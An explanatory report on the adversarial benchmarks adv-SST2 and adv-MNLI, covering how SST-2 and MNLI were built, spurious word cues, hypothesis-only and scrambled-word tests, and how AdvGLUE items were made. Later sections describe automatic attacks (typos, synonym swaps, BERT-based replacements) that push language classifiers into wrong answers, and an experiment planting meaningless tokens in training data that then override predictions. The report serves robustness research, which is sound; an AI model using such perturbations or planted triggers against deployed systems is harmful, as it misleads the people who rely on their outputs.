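# Adversarial test sets for spurious correlations: adv-SST2, adv-MNLI and whether models understand sentences

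## The two tasks and what a validation score measures

An adversarial test set contains items that researchers have written or altered so that machine-learning models tend to get them wrong while people still get them right. Adv-SST2 and adv-MNLI are adversarial versions of two standard benchmarks for language models. In SST-2, a model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in MNLI, it decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the adversarial versions to test how well models that score highly on the ordinary benchmarks handle such items, which alterations cause the most errors, and which models are most robust to them.

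The ordinary scores were already very high by then. The language model ELECTRA (Large), for example, averaged about 93 out of 100 on GLUE, the suite of tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI. Whether such a score means the model understands the sentences depends on what the score measures, and knowing where the sentences came from helps explain that.

### SST-2: sentences from film reviews

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, started from an existing collection of review excerpts from the website Rotten Tomatoes, 11,855 sentences in all. They ran a parser over the sentences to break each one into its grammatical phrases, which gave 215,154 phrases. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated every phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, three workers to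 a phrase. The phrases came up in random order, so a rating reflects how those words read by themselves. (The older collection had taken its labels from the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, which is a different thing.)

SST-2 is the two-class version. Everything on the negative side of the scale is labeled negative, everything on the positive side is labeled positive, and neutral sentences are dropped. That leaves 6,920 whole sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for the final test. The version in general use has nearly ten times as many training examples (67,349) because it also includes phrases. *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the dataset's page on the data- and model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives as its sample item the fragment "hide new secretions from the parental units", labeled negative.

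The sentence "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme" is positive. Changing "most" to "least" makes it negative, though the other eleven words stay the same. Random guessing would score about 50% on SST-2.

### MNLI: pairs of sentences

Each MNLI example pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The reader takes the premise as true and decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew the premises from ten kinds of American English text, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The hypotheses were written by 387 crowdworkers. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, so that one was definitely correct,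 one might be correct and one was definitely incorrect.

These three pairs come from the development set, which is another name for the validation set:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | neutral |
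| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | contradiction |

For the validation and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the first label, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. All five votes matched on 58.2% of pairs. One of the four checkers labeled the lacto-vegetarian pair entailment, and one labeled the girlfriend pair neutral.

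The training set has 392,702 pairs, with premises from five of the ten genres. The validation data consist of a "matched" set of 9,815 pairs from the same five genres and a "mismatched" set of 9,832 pairs from the other five, according to Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*. Each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are about equally common and random guessing scores about 33%. Always choosing the most common label scores 36.5% on the matched test pairs.

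### GLUE, fine-tuning and prompting

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into one benchmark. SST-2 is its sentiment task, and MNLI is the largest of its inference tasks. GLUE scores both by accuracy. The test labels are private, so teams upload their model's answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and an average that determines the model's rank on a public leaderboard. The validation labels are public, so any researcher can compute validation accuracy themselves.

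A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Researchers usually adapt one to tasks like these by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples. The researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label (two for SST-2, three for MNLI) and adjusts the network's weights to make the right labels more probable. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher puts the sentence inside an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", sometimes after a few solved examples, and reads the label from the model's reply. *Mind the instructions* (2023), a study of how prompted models react to changes in wording and data, uses a template of this kind for every input.

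A fine-tuned model can learn a dataset's quirks from tens or hundreds of thousands of its examples. A prompted model sees a handful at most in its prompt, so any crude rules it follows must come mostly from its earlier training. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary GLUE training data to fine-tune the models they tested on AdvGLUE.

### What training and validation examples have in common

Validation accuracy is the share of validation examples on which the model's label matches the official one. To see what it estimates, let D stand for the whole process that produced the dataset: which texts, which workers, which instructions, which rules for throwing items out. A random split sends some of D's output to the training set and some to the validation set. The validation accuracy of a model f is then an estimate of the probability that f(x) = y for a fresh example (x, y) from D. (SST-2 is a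 slightly untidy case, since its training set contains phrases and its validation set only whole sentences, but the reviews and the raters are the same.)

The validation score estimates that quantity fairly well. The standard error is about 0.8 of a percentage point for a model at 94% on the 872 SST-2 sentences, and about 0.3 for a model at 90% on MNLI's matched pairs. A bigger validation set would shrink the error further, but all the examples would still come from D.

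In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the object was and ignored its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. At least three rules (shape, position, size) therefore solve both the training set and the validation set, and testing on more pictures with that layout can't show which one the network learned.

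Sentence datasets also have patterns, though less visible ones. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examines SNLI, an older inference dataset collected in much the same way as MNLI, and conjectures that the writing task shapes the workers' wording. One worker who had to write a false sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks used a simple negation, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." If many workers use "not" to write contradictions, the word will be associated with contradiction in both the training and validation pairs, because the same people wrote both.

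MNLI does guard against some of this. No premise appears in more than one part of the data, so a model can't succeed by remembering premises, and the mismatched pairs use genres that are absent from training. But the change of genre affects the premises, while one pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, under instructions that differed only a little. When Williams and colleagues tested three models of the time, the best scored 72.3% on the matched test pairs and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. That model may have learned something about inference that carries over from one genre to another, or it may have learned the workers' habits, which also carry over. The two scores are compatible with either explanation or with a mixture of both, which seems most likely.

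### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, call a correlation between input and answer spurious if it is an artefact of the data and does not indicate how to do the task. In this report, the term covers any link between an input feature and the label that holds in a dataset but does not define the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a link instead of the sentence's meaning.

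In the sentiment task, reviewers mostly use the word "compelling" as praise, so a sentence that contains it is probably positive, and a model could learn to label every such sentence positive. This rule classifies the Roger Dodger sentence correctly but misclassifies its "least compelling" twin. The word is real evidence about sentiment, and human readers use it too. The rule is a shortcut because it ignores how the rest of the sentence affects the word's meaning.

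For inference, the standard example of a spurious correlation is negation. Among MNLI development examples that contain a negation, 48% are contradictions, compared with about a third overall, so predicting contradiction whenever a negation appears beats guessing. But this rule gives the wrong label when the premise is "The shop was shut all day" and the hypothesis is "The shop was not open at noon", because the premise entails the hypothesis.

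A dataset can contain spurious correlations that a model doesn't use, so a spurious correlation in the data doesn't imply a shortcut in the model. The validation score doesn't show whether the model uses such correlations. Suppose that 1,000 review sentences contain a word of praise and 900 of them are positive. A model that predicts "positive" from the word alone scores 90% on these sentences, and so does a model that uses the whole sentence but gets 10% of them wrong for unrelated reasons.

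### What a complementary set adds

We can also test each model on examples where the correlation fails, such as the 100 sentences in which the word of praise misleads. The first model scores zero on these, and the second still scores about 90% if its errors are spread evenly. A test set used this way alongside the ordinary validation set is called a complementary set. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes the usual practice, in which researchers measure accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution and on challenging examples from a different distribution, and take a poor result on the latter as a sign that the model depends on the correlation.

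That inference holds only if the new examples still have a clear right answer. Geirhos and colleagues make this one of their conditions for a good test of this kind. Replacing the photographs with white noise would make the test different from the training data, but the images would have no right answer.

SST-2's source paper contains a small complementary test set that predates the term "shortcut learning". Socher and colleagues compared their new network, which builds up the sentiment of a sentence phrase by phrase along its grammatical structure, with simpler classifiers, including one that counts pairs of neighbouring words and ignores all other word order. On the ordinary test sentences, the network scored 85.4% and the word-pair counter 83.1%. The researchers then negated 21 positive sentences and checked how often each model's prediction correctly flipped from positive to negative.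 The network's prediction flipped on 15 sentences (71.4%) and the word-pair counter's on 4 (19.0%). The sample is tiny, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and the ordinary test scores did not reveal it.

A complementary set rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it, though. A model could do well on those 21 sentences with an even cruder rule, by turning negative whenever a negation appears. To test for this, Socher and colleagues made a second set by negating negative sentences. "The movie was not terrible" isn't necessarily positive, but a model should score it as less negative than "The movie was terrible". A model with the crude rule would score it as more negative. The network's score moved in the right direction on 81.8% of these sentences, and the word-pair counter's on 27.3%.

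## How a model can score well by relying on single words

The people who write or select the sentences can unintentionally pair some words with one label more often than with another. Training then strengthens any use of those words that makes the right labels more probable. The validation sentences come from the same source, so relying on those words works there too.

### How words come to go with labels

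The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI seem to have relied on habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* describes several of them in SNLI. Workers often wrote definitely true hypotheses by making the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", a beach to "outdoors", or an exact number to "some" or "at least". They wrote hypotheses that might be true by adding a purpose or a detail that the premise doesn't mention, and false ones by negating the premise or picking an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

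The resulting correlations can be very strong. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted neighbouring word pairs in SNLI's training data. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and 86% of the examples with "is sleeping" are contradictions. The figure is 85% even for "a cat", probably because SNLI's premises are photo captions and many of the photos show dogs.

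MNLI's cues are weaker and more scattered. "Because" appears in 4.1% of the neutral hypotheses. Of the five words that most clearly indicate contradiction, the most common appears in only 7.6% of contradictions. A model gains little from any one of these words, so it has to learn many of them.

SST-2's correlations come from the choice of material, since nobody wrote its sentences to fit a label. Film critics use some words to praise and others to complain, and a name can become associated with praise if critics mostly like the person's films. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, give the example of a classifier that treats "Spielberg" as a sign of praise and so misjudges a sentence about one of his disappointments. To find such words in BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, they listed the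 words with the most influence on its output, dropped those that mattered equally in restaurant reviews, and kept those that changed the accuracy most when replaced by a synonym. Human judges then read sample sentences and decided whether each word really determined the sentiment.

Before any filtering, the judges counted only 1 of the 50 most influential words on SST-2 as a shortcut. The words were mostly ordinary sentiment words, with ones like "terrific" and "impeccable" at the top of the list. A model that ignores context can still misread such words, as with "compelling" in "least compelling". After both filters, the judges counted 16 of 50 as shortcuts, including "sitcom" and "recycled". On reviews of kitchen products, they counted 39 of 50 even before filtering, and many of those were brand names.

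### What training and validation reward

Fine-tuning lowers a model's average loss over the training examples. For classification, the loss on one example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. This loss depends only on p, not on how the model arrived at it.

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and every example contains a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time. A model that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69. If it learns to give 0.9 to whichever label the cue suggests, its average loss falls by about half, to about 0.33, without using the rest of the sentence.

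Now compare this cue-only model with one that ignores the cue, uses the whole sentence and gets 85% right, with its errors spread evenly:

| Test set | Cue agrees with the label | Cue-only model | Whole-sentence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation set | 90% of examples | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced set | 50% of examples | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed set | 0% of examples | 0% | 85% |

The cue-only model has the highest validation accuracy. Researchers usually pick the model with the best validation score, so they will pick the one that fails completely on the reversed set.

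A model that has learned both to use the cue and to read the whole sentence can still fail on the reversed set. If the errors of the two methods are independent, they give different answers on 22% of validation examples. Only the cue is right in 13.5% of all examples, and only the whole-sentence reading is right in 8.5%. The model therefore gets the highest validation accuracy by following the cue whenever the two differ. It then scores 90% on validation and zero on the reversed set, even though it could score 85% there by following the whole-sentence reading. A very low score on a reversed set thus shows which evidence the model follows, but the model may still be able to process the sentence.

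Real datasets are less tidy, since a sentence can contain several cues that point in different directions, or none. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary data usually have higher accuracy on data from other sources too, but *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues) found that this pattern often comes from averaging over very different examples. Within widely used benchmarks, the paper identified subsets where the ranking reversed and models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the shifted test set. The researchers searched for such subsets, so the result shows that reversals exist but gives little evidence of how often they would occur on an arbitrary test set.

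### Competency problems and a test for word cues

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start with a strict standard for how evenly a word should be spread across labels. In *Competency Problems*, they define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. If the features are words, exactly half of the examples containing any given word should have each label in a two-label task, and exactly a third in a three-label task.

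Gardner and colleagues argue that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a test of language understanding, because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, or in a phrase like "amazingly dull", so a competent speaker wouldn't judge a review from that word alone. This is a very broad use of "spurious", and not everyone accepts it. Gardner and colleagues themselves grant that a system built only to sort film reviews should use "amazing", because the word does go with praise in real reviews.

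They then model how human bias gets into a dataset. For example, a pool of sentences might contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews. Someone draws sentences from the pool and rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain the word. This leaves 1 − r negative sentences for every positive one, so the positive share among the collected sentences with "amazing" is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, 1,000 drawn sentences with the word yield 500 positive and 250 negative ones, so two thirds of those collected are positive.

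Collecting ten times as many sentences turns counts of 500 and 250 into 5,000 and 2,500, which is the same proportion. More data from a biased process only makes the bias easier to detect. Hiring more workers helps where their biases differ, because one worker's favorite phrases offset another's. It doesn't remove biases they share, such as those caused by common instructions, so MNLI's large pool of workers gives little protection against these.

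Gardner and colleagues test for such biases with a standard statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation in p̂, so z measures how large the imbalance is relative to that variation.

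If a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses and 450 of them are contradictions, p̂ is 0.45. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. The difference is 0.117 and the denominator is about 0.0149, so z is about 7.8. If the word occurred in only 100 hypotheses, 45 of them contradictions, z would be about 2.5.

Whether a z of 2.5 is high depends on how many words the researcher tests, because a few out of thousands will look unbalanced by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested all of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI and used a threshold of about 5, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm at about 1%. The first word is well above that threshold and the second is below it, though 45% of the examples containing each word are contradictions.

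The test also flags very common words with a very slight imbalance. It would flag a word with 100,000 occurrences if about 34.1% of them had one label, against an expected 33.3%. This is why the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"). For entailment, the top word was "there". A high z is therefore good evidence that the dataset has a bias, but the bias may be of little use to a model, since a word that raises the probability of a label from 33.3% to 34.1% is nearly worthless by itself.

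To test whether models respond to these words, the researchers gave single words in place of sentences to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A similar model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very different from what these models normally see, as Gardner and colleagues point out, so the experiment shows a general leaning toward a label but doesn't measure how much that leaning matters inside a full sentence.

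### Answering without the premise

Inference datasets allow a more direct check. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, so if it does much better, the hypotheses must give away some of the answers.

The first results come from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses alone. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MNLI's matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set. Always choosing the most common label scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. The small gap between the two MNLI scores suggests that the workers' habits carry over to new genres, so a good mismatched score is weak evidence that a model isn't using shortcuts.

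Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten inference datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network clearly beat the score from always guessing the most common label, and it reached 55.5% on matched MNLI. They also noted, in the models' defence, that a hypothesis can be implausible in itself, and a model that labels it a contradiction may be using knowledge about the world, which is arguably part of understanding language. It is harder to defend a model's reliance on giveaway words in this way.

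Román Jaimes repeated the test on SNLI in 2025 with ELECTRA-Small, a small model related to the one mentioned earlier. It scored 89.4% when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. The hypotheses still contain clues to the label, as one would expect, since the dataset is the same.

These percentages include lucky guesses. As a rough correction, suppose each hypothesis either gives its label away completely or gives no hint, so that the model guesses and is right a third of the time. A score of 61.6% then means that about 42% of SNLI's hypotheses give the label away. The fastText score on matched MNLI works out to about 31%. (In reality most hints are partial, so more hypotheses than this contain some hint and fewer are complete giveaways.)

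Román Jaimes concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI probably comes from spurious correlations, but this conclusion is too strong. The hypothesis-only model shows only how many examples can be answered without the premise. A model given both sentences may get the same examples right by comparing them, just as a student can properly solve a multiple-choice question that has a giveaway option.

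To measure how far ordinary models depended on the giveaways, the 2018 researchers split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had mislabeled. The best of three inference models scored 77.0% on all of matched MNLI, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The researchers took this gap as evidence that the models relied heavily on the giveaways.

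The drop is large, but the split exaggerates the contrast. If "no" usually signals contradiction, fastText classifies those contradictions correctly, so they all go into the easy part. The examples with "no" that remain in the hard part mostly have another label. The hard part is therefore closer to the reversed set in the table above than to a balanced one. The researchers noted this problem when they considered using such a filter to clean the training data.

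Another approach is to train a model normally, on both sentences, and remove the premise only at test time. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports this experiment for MNLI. BERT and two newer, similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, the same as always choosing the most common label. Two older networks scored higher, about 37% to 38% for one and 45% for the other. The paper treats this as a bad sign because it means these networks were classifying pairs without using the premise.

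The experiment rules out the simplest kind of shortcut, a fixed rule that depends only on the hypothesis. But the newer models could still rely on "nobody" or "never" when a premise is present. A model that has never seen a missing premise may give nearly every example the same label, which would also produce a score of about 35%.

### Scrambled sentences

A model that relies on single words should also be insensitive to word order. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this with RoBERTa, which scored 87.3% on matched MNLI after fine-tuning. They left each premise unchanged and put the words of the hypothesis in alphabetical order, reverse order, or a random order that kept no two neighbouring words together. Then they counted how often the model gave the same label as before.

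| Change to the word order | Same label as before, MNLI | Same label as before, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Reversed | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| Random | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| Expected if the model chose labels at random | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The model's confidence was also high, averaging about 95% on the alphabetized MNLI hypotheses. Alphabetizing one hypothesis to "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" lowered the predicted probability of entailment only from 0.99 to 0.97. Crowdworkers judged about 95% of the rearranged sentences to be meaningless.

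Gupta and colleagues also replaced each hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order. RoBERTa labeled 90.5% of these pairs as entailment. The model had evidently learned to predict entailment when a hypothesis shares most of its words with the premise, a shortcut that the test set HANS was built to expose.

They also trained models only on scrambled sentences and tested them on normal ones. On SST-2, the model trained this way scored 92.0%, compared with 94.0% for the model trained on normal sentences. On MNLI, it kept at least 97% of the normal model's accuracy. Models can therefore learn most of what they need to score well on these datasets from the words without their order.

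This doesn't quite show that the models treated sentences as bags of words, because RoBERTa changed its answer on about a fifth of the MNLI pairs. If it had ignored word order entirely, it would have kept the same label every time. Even a model that does ignore word order can use far more than a single cue such as the word "not". It can compare all the words of the hypothesis with all the words of the premise, and match "imperative" with "important", without using the structure of either sentence.

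Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 450 damaged MNLI examples as best they could. The crowdworkers chose the correct label 35% of the time, against 77% for undamaged examples. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the model's 79% for rearranged hypotheses, because the 450 examples covered nine kinds of damage, including several that deleted or replaced words. The model's figure also counts agreement with its own earlier answers, some of which were wrong.

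### Which cues models take up

The evidence so far shows that word cues exist and that models can do well with little else. It does not show which cues a given model uses, and researchers have recently begun to test this by planting or removing cues.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted one date, unrelated to the content, at a random place in every training text of one class. They fine-tuned models on these texts with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. They then put dates into all 25,000 texts of a two-class test set. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts (98.7%) to class 0. When the dates were in class 1 during training, the model assigned 24,488 (98.0%) to class 1. Without any planted dates, the split was about 14,000 to 11,000.

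One meaningless token was therefore enough to override the content of nearly every text. In training, however, that token predicted the label perfectly, which few natural cues do, though "nobody is" in SNLI comes close. In other runs, the researchers planted tokens in only half of one class's training texts, but made them 10% of the length of each of those texts. They measured the damage as the gap between a model's accuracy on test texts with the planted tokens and on clean ones. On film reviews, the smallest model had a gap of 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 points at rank 64.

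The researchers conclude that larger models and longer training don't solve the problem, and a model with 24 billion parameters did have a gap of 12.3 points. But on the same film reviews, the gap for Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was under 1 point at every rank. Increasing training from 500 to 30,000 steps also cut the smallest model's rank-1 gap from 20.1 to 5.3 points. Larger size and longer training seem to help in some settings, but not reliably.

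The strength of the spurious correlation in the training data also matters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares several methods of further training on data with either 10% or 90% spurious correlation. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every type of task.

When two cues predict the label equally well, the correlation alone can't determine which one the model learns. Suppose every training passage in one class is computer code with Spanish text and every passage in the other is English prose. The language and the presence of code both predict the labels perfectly. A language model fine-tuned on such data and then tested on Spanish prose and English code sorts the passages by language.

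Experiments in 2026 paired off 37 text features in this way, mostly on a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, and gave each feature a "strength" based on the results, much like a chess rating. When the experimenters left out one pair and calculated the strengths from the rest, the stronger feature won the omitted contest 92.4% of the time. Conspicuous surface properties, such as the language of the text, ranked above properties that depend on meaning, such as whether the text makes a false claim. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to use generally shifted it toward that feature. This work is exploratory and used passages that a language model wrote for the purpose, but it suggests that a model can rely on a surface cue even when the intended feature is just as informative.

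Planted cues and artificial pairings can't show what a model relies on when it is trained on the original MNLI data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa after normal training on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model 5,000 examples without their labels and had it propose surface patterns, each written as short code that checks whether an example has the pattern. They kept ten of the 625 proposed patterns, all clearly associated with a label in two separate portions of the data.

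They then tested whether the classifiers used each pattern. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer, and a second language model checked the result. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, the answer had stayed the same in 94. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly after the rewrite, Ravuru and Srivastava counted the pattern as one that the classifier used. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. Five of the patterns illustrate the range:

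| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples with the pattern | Average drop in probability after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 points | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 points | both |
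| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 points | neither |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it's absent, so a ratio of 1 means no association. The pattern with the largest effect, shared words, has one of the lower odds ratios but occurs in most entailment pairs. The pattern with the highest ratio is rare, and the test didn't show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong correlation that didn't become a shortcut.

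This pattern is a weak example, though, because its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than that of some patterns that passed. It probably failed because too few examples contain it for the result to be statistically significant, in which case it's unclear whether the models use it. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. Three contradiction patterns that BERT used in every run each had an effect close to zero on RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data.

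Removing the negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points on average, which would rarely change the answer of a model that starts out 95% sure. The effect of negation alone may be even smaller, since the rewrites removed several patterns at once from examples that contained more than one. The MNLI models do use negation as a cue, but these figures don't fit a model that simply answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not".

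On SST-2, the same procedure found ten sentiment-word patterns with an average odds ratio of 4.94. Five were common enough to test, and BERT used none of them, since removing the words changed the predicted probability by about 0.3 points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because sentiment words express what the label records.

That result does not prove that BERT uses more than single words to classify film reviews. A rewrite has to remove a word such as "terrible" while keeping the sentence negative, and the easiest way to do that is to use another negative word. A classifier that only counted positive and negative words would give the same answer before and after. Exposing that shortcut requires sentences whose overall sentiment is the opposite of what their positive or negative words suggest.

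## How adv-SST2 and adv-MNLI are built

Wang and colleagues mostly used automatic search rather than writing sentences by hand. They took ordinary SST-2 and MNLI items, ran programs to find small edits that made a model answer wrongly, and threw out the edits that seemed to change the right answer as well. This works even if nobody knows in advance which cues the model uses, because an edit succeeds by disturbing something the model relied on. But the search doesn't identify the cue, so a reader has to work it out from the edit.

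To these items they added some with stock text appended and some that people had written. In all, they drew on 14 methods.

### Source items and surrogate models

The edits start from GLUE's validation data. Wang and colleagues used all 872 SST-2 sentences but, to save computing time, only a sample of 1,000 cases from the much larger MNLI data.

Two of their published examples illustrate the later steps. The SST-2 example is a positive sentence about a film whose "primitive force" seems "to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The MNLI example, labeled entailment, has the premise "uh-huh how about any matching programs" and the hypothesis "What about matching programs?".

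The search needs a model to attack, called the surrogate model. Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, which combines the outputs of several networks. All three surrogates were trained on GLUE. A typical word-level attack first ranks a sentence's words by importance, for example by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the probability of the right label falls. It then tries replacements for the most important words until the model's answer changes. Some attacks, called "white-box" attacks, also use the model's internal numbers to calculate which change would hurt its prediction most.

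The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a version that the model gets wrong:

ASR = (number of inputs with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) / (number of inputs with f(x) = y)

Here x is the original input, y is its label, f is the surrogate model and A(x) is the altered input. If a model classifies 800 of the 872 sentences correctly and an attack alters 600 of those so that the model misclassifies them, the rate is 75%. The 72 sentences the model already got wrong don't count.

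Averaged over the three surrogates, the rates on SST-2 ranged from 0.6% for AdvFever, which can only rewrite sentences that fit its templates, to 97.7% for a method called T3. A bad attack can also have a high rate, because the formula compares the model's new answer with the old label. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the model then answers "negative", the model is right, but the attack still counts as a success. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a "curated" rate, which counts only the successes that survived their filters. It was below 11% for every attack.

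### Edits to single words

The simplest edits are typos, made by an attack called TextBugger. It can insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or with a lookalike (a zero for an "o"). It inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six letters and swaps letters only in words of more than four.

In the film review, "bubble" became "bybble", and the surrogates' answer changed from positive to negative. (Wang and colleagues list this example both under typos and under an attack that combines typos with other kinds of edit.) A reader barely notices the change, but BERT and RoBERTa break unfamiliar strings into fragments, so whatever they had learned about the whole word no longer applies. "Bubble" conveys little sentiment, which suggests that the surrogates had little basis for their original answer.

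In the MNLI pair, a typo changed "matching" to "mathcing" in the premise, and the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. The two sentences originally shared three words ("about", "matching" and "programs"), and the typo left two. Ravuru and Srivastava identified sharing more than two words as one of the cues for entailment, and the typo removed it. That cue's average effect was too small to overturn a confident answer, so the typo probably affected the model in other ways too.

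TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts where the word occurs, and takes as candidates the 50 words with the most similar vectors. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Wang and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.8 for the sentiment task and 0.7 for the others.

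*DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, shows an AdvGLUE sentence in which replacing "experienced" with "skilled" was enough to make GPT-4 misjudge the sentiment. A synonym keeps the meaning of the original word, but it may be rare in the training data or occur mostly with the other label. A classifier that relies on associations between particular words and labels is therefore vulnerable to synonyms even when a reader sees no difference in meaning.

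BERT-ATTACK uses BERT, which was trained partly to fill in hidden words, to generate up to 48 replacements for an important word based on its context. A replacement can fit the context but change the meaning, as "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the film was ___", so the attack uses synonym dictionaries and a similarity threshold of 0.4 to screen out opposites.

AdvGLUE's *The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2)*, a page of examples on the benchmark's website, includes a review that says a "clever idea" is "far less funny than the original". BERT-ATTACK changed "less" to "smaller", and the model's prediction changed from negative to positive. "Less" made the comparison critical, and the remaining sentiment words, "clever" and "funny", are positive. A reader can probably guess what "far smaller funny" should mean, but only after mentally correcting the phrase.

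In one MNLI pair, the premise describes a woman who "flung back the left side of her coat", and the hypothesis is about the length of the coat. BERT-ATTACK changed "coat", the only content word the sentences shared, to "sleeve" in the premise, and the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction.

SememePSO finds substitutes in HowNet, a database that breaks word senses into basic units of meaning called sememes. Words with matching sememes can replace each other. The method then looks for the best combination of replacements with a particle swarm, a search that keeps many versions of the sentence at once (60 here). Each version changes step by step to resemble both its own best form so far and the best form found by any of them.

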